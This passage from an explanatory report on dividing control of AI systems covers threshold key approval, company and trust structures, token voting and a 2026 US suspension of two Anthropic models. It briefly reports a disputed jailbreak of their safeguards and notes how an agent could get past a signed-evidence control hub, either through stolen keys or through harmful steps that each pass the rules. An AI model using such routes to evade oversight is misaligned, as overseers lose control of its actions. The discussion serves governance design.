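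Their plan depends on cloud companies in rival countries sharing records, and it does not cover people who own their chips. Ansari notes that software for recognising AI training from power use and network traffic becomes less accurate when the training is spread across several providers. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calculates that a determined developer could exceed the existing thresholds on scattered, unregistered hardware, and recommends registering chips, encouraging whistleblowers and limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered machines. Barnett considers similar limits and warns that lower thresholds make monitoring harder and more intrusive.

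Lawmakers can at least close the easiest loophole by counting the compute used to train a model across all its training runs. California's SB 53 already counts compute from both the original training and the developer's later changes to the model. A regulator could check the total against a training transcript, which would show when one run began with the weights from another.

Epoch AI concludes more generally that regulators can reach a model by watching data centres only if it is larger than decentralised projects can train. Regulators can find the projects of 2026, which advertise for participants and publish their progress, and could write to Pluralis or Covenant AI with questions. But both companies want to remove the need for a central operator or trusted participants. If they succeed, a law that places its duties on "the developer" might apply to nobody, unless it also covered whoever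 publishes the training software or sells access to the finished model.

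## Dividing authority and measuring who still holds it

Several parties can share control of a model without distributing copies or pieces of it across the internet. The benefits supplier could keep the weights on its own computers while other parties decide whether to approve any change to them. Courts and auditors would still know who holds the model and where to find it.

### Threshold approval

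Threshold approval requires at least *k* of *n* parties to consent to an action. This makes reckless action much rarer than if any party could act alone, as the three-of-five example showed, but only if nobody can bypass it. Cryptographic keys can enforce the requirement.

One method splits a single secret key among the holders. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the system picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and gives each holder a different point on it, (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two holders can use their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. If *k* holders are required, a curve of degree *k* − 1 replaces the line. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that one share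 gives no hint of the key.

The weakness of this method is that whoever reassembles the key then has all of it. For a running system, it is usually safer to give each holder a separate signing key and have the machine count signatures. In the benefits system, the holders might be the supplier, the authority, its auditor, an ombudsman and a claimants' association. A change to the model would take five steps.

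1. The supplier publishes a hash of the new weights, with its test results and its reasons for the change.
2. Each holder examines the proposal and, if satisfied, signs the hash together with an expiry date.
3. The secure enclave that runs the model checks the signatures and loads the new weights only if at least three are valid.
4. The enclave records the change in a log, and every holder keeps a copy.
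5. The authority accepts only drafts that the enclave has signed, so the supplier cannot use another machine.

Different actions need different thresholds.

| Action | Consent needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights or rewrite the standing instructions | Three of five | Either change could reverse thousands of decisions |
| Update the database of law | Supplier and authority | Updates are routine, and anyone can compare the database with the published law |
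| Suspend the system for 72 hours | Any one holder, once a month | Officials can draft decisions by hand |
| Extend a suspension | Three of five | One holder should not be able to block the service for good |
| Replace a holder or change these rules | Four of five | With a lower threshold, three holders could expel the other two |

Emergencies are the hardest case to design for. If each of five holders independently answers within an hour 80 percent of the time, at least three will answer in that hour 94 percent of the time, at least four 74 percent of the time, and all five only 33 percent of the time. The rules could let two holders install an urgent repair that expires after a few days unless a third confirms it.

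People also bend the rules when they have to. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's addresses, protects the master key to the internet's address directory with equipment that normally requires at least three of seven outside key-holders to attend in person. In April 2020 the pandemic stopped them from travelling, so several sent their keys to ICANN's staff by courier. The staff then signed enough records for nine months instead of the usual three. This was reasonable, but during the signing the staff held keys that outsiders were supposed to hold as a check on them.

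Thresholds fail more seriously when the holders are not really separate. Ronin, a blockchain service for a video game, required signatures from five of nine computers before it released money. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine. The owner of a fifth had once let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, and nobody had cancelled the permission. In March 2022 thieves broke into Sky Mavis's systems and took about $600 million.

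AI agents may need approval far more often than a model needs new weights. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes letting an agent plan freely but not carry out certain risky actions itself. The agent must collect signed evidence from independent sources and submit it to a program called a hub, which checks it against a fixed rule. To deploy new software, for example, the agent needs evidence that the software passed its tests, that a scan found no serious security flaws and that at least two reviewers approved. Each piece of evidence applies to one request and soon expires, so the agent cannot reuse an old approval.

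The scheme exists as a prototype, and Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that it depends on honest sources and well-guarded keys. In the software example, a single code-review service reports both approvals, so anyone who stole its key could forge both. An agent could also pursue a harmful aim through steps that each satisfy the rules. Collecting the evidence takes time, so the method is too slow for routine work.

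*A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to shared data and models. A dataset's owners might require signatures from named people before anyone downloads it. One program checks the signatures and issues a permission, and a separate program releases the data only with that permission. The owners can then change their rule without rebuilding every program that controls access to the data. But whoever controls the checking program can open everything it protects, so changes to that program need threshold approval too.

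### Boards, trusts and founders' shares

Company law has older ways to divide control. OpenAI gave a nonprofit board authority over its business so that investors would not have final control. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman had returned, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him soon left the board. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but using it could have left the company with few employees. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit has owned about a quarter of the business and appointed its directors, who could face the same choice between reversing a dismissal and losing most of the staff.

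Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This allows directors to put safety before profit but does little to require it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a member of the public harmed by a decision cannot.

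Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees, according to the company, have no financial interest in it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. By October 2026 it could elect four of seven. However, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of those four seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, so he would have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three.

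Anthropic further divided its votes to sell shares to the public. The terms below come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | 49.9% of general votes, however many shares exist |
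| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The co-founders have to act together. If most of them cannot agree, their share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, and the share lapses if the number of remaining co-founders stays below three for 90 days. These rules prevent any one co-founder from ruling alone. The share also lets them keep control after giving away most of their wealth, as each has pledged to do. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had extra votes before.

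Accounts of the trust's power differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) calls the trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it would have to work through the directors it elects. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would run the company only after enough founders had left. The trust's governing agreement is secret, so outsiders cannot check how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

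These arrangements protect Anthropic well from investors who want quick profits, but they do much less to protect the public from the founders' own mistakes. Publishing the trust agreement and filling vacant seats by a fixed deadline would help, and neither would reveal anything useful to a competitor.

### Public ownership and votes by token

Apertus, the Swiss model that scored well on documentation, is a promising case of public ownership with divided control. Two public universities and a national computing centre built it together and released its weights, so a minister who disliked its answers could press for changes to the next version but could not alter copies already in use. A public stake in a private company may give the public no control. Anthropic has put about 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg, but they are Class N shares without ordinary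 votes.

Some blockchain projects are instead run as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which members vote on proposals and software carries out the result. Each digital token usually carries a vote, and anyone can buy tokens. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* (Singh, Lu and colleagues) suggests that communities could vote this way on which data to acquire and how to train and deploy a model. Software would handle routine matters, and members would decide major ones.

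They also recognise that anonymity lets attackers sabotage a shared model without consequences. They propose a network of well-resourced "super-nodes" to enforce the rules. This could work, but it would give a few large participants much of the power that the system was meant to spread. Allen and colleagues found that mainstream AI developers had yet to adopt decentralised governance in any real way.

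Token votes can be captured with borrowed money. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few seconds, used it to gain a two-thirds majority in a project called Beanstalk, and passed a proposal that emptied the project's funds, causing a loss of about $182 million. A waiting period between buying tokens and voting would have prevented this, because nobody could have borrowed so much for long.

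The other problem is that few people vote. In July 2024 a group of investors in Compound, a lending service, proposed moving about $24 million of Compound's tokens into a scheme the group designed. The proposal passed by roughly 682,000 votes to 634,000, out of 10 million tokens in existence. Votes for and against came to only 13 percent of all tokens, so less than 7 percent was enough to win. The group gave up the plan after other members objected and offered a compromise.

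Voting could also be a way to judge whether an AI system's reasoning is sound. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose that programs, AI models and human experts check pieces of a model's reasoning, with more weight given to the votes of those who have staked more money. They calculate that the result stays correct even if 30 percent of participants are hostile. In tests the system was right 72.4 percent of the time, so honest checkers still made many mistakes. A wealthy attacker might also buy a larger stake, and AI checkers built on the same model would tend to make the same errors.

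### Testing a claim of decentralisation

When a seller calls a system decentralised, usually only one part of it is. A buyer can test the claim by dividing the system into layers and asking, for each one, who can change it, exclude users, read their data or stop the service. The table applies this test to a benefits authority that runs an open-weight model on rented cloud servers.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can exclude the authority | Who can read the files | Who can stop the service |
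|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturer, by updating their built-in software | Manufacturer, or a government that bans the sale | Nobody, unless the chips have a hidden flaw | Usually nobody, once installed |
| Cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, unless an enclave protects them | Cloud company |
| Weights | The authority, in its own copy | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Updates | Developer | Developer, by keeping the next version private | Nobody | Nobody, since the old version still runs |
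| Interface | Firm that maintains the officials' software | The same firm | The same firm | The same firm |
| Money | Ministry that sets the budget | The ministry | Public auditors, in some cases | The ministry |
| Law | Parliament | Courts and regulators | Courts, by order | Courts and regulators |

The cloud company, the interface firm and the ministry could each stop the service alone, even though nobody can take the weights away. To judge how much that matters, the buyer should take four further steps.

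1. Combine any parties with the same owner, employer or government, since they may act as one.
2. Estimate how long it would take to replace each party. A cloud company that the authority could leave in a day has much less power over it than one it would need a year to leave.
3. Ask for the contracts, the list of key-holders and the rule for changing that list.
4. Ask when one party last refused something another wanted, and what happened. If nobody has ever refused, run a drill in which one party withdraws.

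### Counting who holds control

Where power depends on shares, such as votes or computing capacity, two numbers summarise how concentrated it is. The Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, is the fewest parties who together hold a majority. With the shares in descending order, it is the smallest *m* for which

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s<sub>m</sub>* > 50%.

The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of all the shares:

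*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s<sub>n</sub>*².

Suppose seven parties hold 30, 25, 15, 10, 10, 5 and 5 percent. The largest two together hold 55 percent, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2. The Herfindahl index is 900 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives 5, so control is about as concentrated as if five equal parties shared it. American merger guidelines from 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

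Both numbers depend on counting the parties correctly. If one company secretly owned the two largest holders, the coefficient would be 1 and the index 3,500. Ronin's rule appeared to require five separate parties, but a thief could satisfy it by breaking into only one company.

The coefficient also needs adjusting when a decision requires more than a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, the largest three of the seven parties could pass a proposal, and the largest two could block one.

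The table gives both measures for several parts of the AI industry. The cloud shares are Synergy Research Group's estimates for mid-2025, and the figure for AI in business software comes from the World Economic Forum's article.

| What the parties share | Shares | Nakamoto coefficient | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC, almost all | 1 | Close to 10,000 |
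| Cloud computing | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | 3 | At least 1,469 |
| AI built into American business software | Three providers, 88% together | 1 or 2 | At least 2,581 |
| Computing for Covenant-72B | About 17 participants, if all contributed equally | 9 | 588 |
| Choosing Covenant-72B's design and data | One team | 1 | 10,000 |

The last two rows describe the same training network, so a measure of its computers alone would be misleading.

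Voting power in token-voting organisations is often very concentrated. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis studied ten large DAOs in 2022 and found that fewer than 1 percent of token holders had 90 percent of the voting power. Such figures can overstate concentration, since some of the biggest holders may be exchanges that keep tokens for many customers, or understate it, since one person can own many accounts.

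Token ownership figures also leave out emergency powers, such as a foundation's power to halt a network. In July 2024 thieves stole about $8 million from users of Bittensor, the blockchain network that Covenant-72B's organisers later used. The foundation behind Bittensor responded by halting ordinary transactions across the whole network, which probably saved users money.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

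On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

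The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyberweapon and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

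The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used a type of letter that imposes an export licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The government does not publish such letters, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Tech Policy Press points out that export rules deal mainly with transfers of a particular item, but customers use a hosted model continuously and never receive its weights. An essay for the Harvard Law Review raised the further difficulty that the outputs a foreigner might obtain do not exist yet.

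The models stopped running despite these objections. Customers could normally reach Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as from Anthropic directly, but all four routes depended on Anthropic's permission to serve the model. Anthropic's trustees, founders and shareholders could not overrule the department, so the Nakamoto coefficient at the legal layer was 1.

Formal votes were also a poor measure of influence in this case. The demonstration that alarmed the government reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon holds mainly non-voting shares, yet its complaint seems to have had more effect than any shareholder vote could have.

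The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on procedures for future models. The department kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers said the episode strengthened the case for Europe to have its own AI. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to be more reluctant to commit to American models.

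An open-weight model on a foreign authority's own computers would have kept working. That is useful if the model drafts benefit decisions, but it would be dangerous if the model really could produce cyberweapons.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process with clear standards, so the dispute is mainly about who must agree to a block and on what evidence. A law could let one department block a model briefly, then require a court or an independent panel to review the evidence before the block is extended. The government could still act within hours, but it could not keep a model off the market for weeks without that review.

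### The costs of dividing control

Divided control slows urgent repairs as well as reckless changes. If a security flaw is exposing claimants' files, the authority cannot wait for a monthly meeting of key-holders. Temporary powers that expire automatically are the best answer, provided the key-holders review each use afterwards. If they renew the powers every time without discussion, the powers become permanent in practice.

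Shared approval can also make people careless, because each signer may assume that another has checked the change. Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme reduces this problem by having each source vouch for one specific fact. In the benefits system, the auditor could sign for the test results and the authority's lawyers for the instructions. If a change then caused wrongful refusals, investigators could tell from the log whose check had failed. But some facts would have only one checker, so the most important ones need two.

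Collusion is harder to prevent because key-holders can agree in private. They may also drift into it, for instance if the supplier pays the auditor and funds the claimants' association. Fixed terms, conflict-of-interest rules and published reasons for each decision make collusion riskier. Secret ballots discourage vote-buying because the buyer cannot check how a key-holder voted, but they also hide the votes from claimants. For a small group of named key-holders, open votes are usually better because claimants need to know who approved a harmful change.

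An injured person may also have nobody to sue. The founders of bZx, a trading service, transferred control to a group of token holders, later called Ooki DAO, partly in the hope of escaping regulators. But in June 2023 an American court held that the DAO could be sued and ordered it to pay a penalty of about $640,000, although nobody had appeared to defend it. In a case against Lido DAO in November 2024, another court allowed a claim to proceed that large investors were partners and could be liable for the organisation's debts. These decisions help claimants, but tracing anonymous members in several countries could still cost more than a wrongly refused benefit is worth.

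Lawmakers can attach duties to what people do rather than to what they call themselves. Allen and colleagues describe a precedent from 2013, when the US Treasury's financial crimes office treated people who exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. An AI law could similarly cover anyone who sells access to a model, approves changes to it or runs its interface, but exempt people who only lend it a computer. It could also require a registered, insured company to take responsibility for any system used for important decisions.

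The simplest protection for claimants is to keep the public authority legally responsible for every decision it issues, whoever built or approved the model. A claimant who was wrongly refused could then appeal against the authority without having to identify the key-holders. The authority could recover its costs from the supplier under their contract, and it would have a strong reason to find out who controls the system before buying it.
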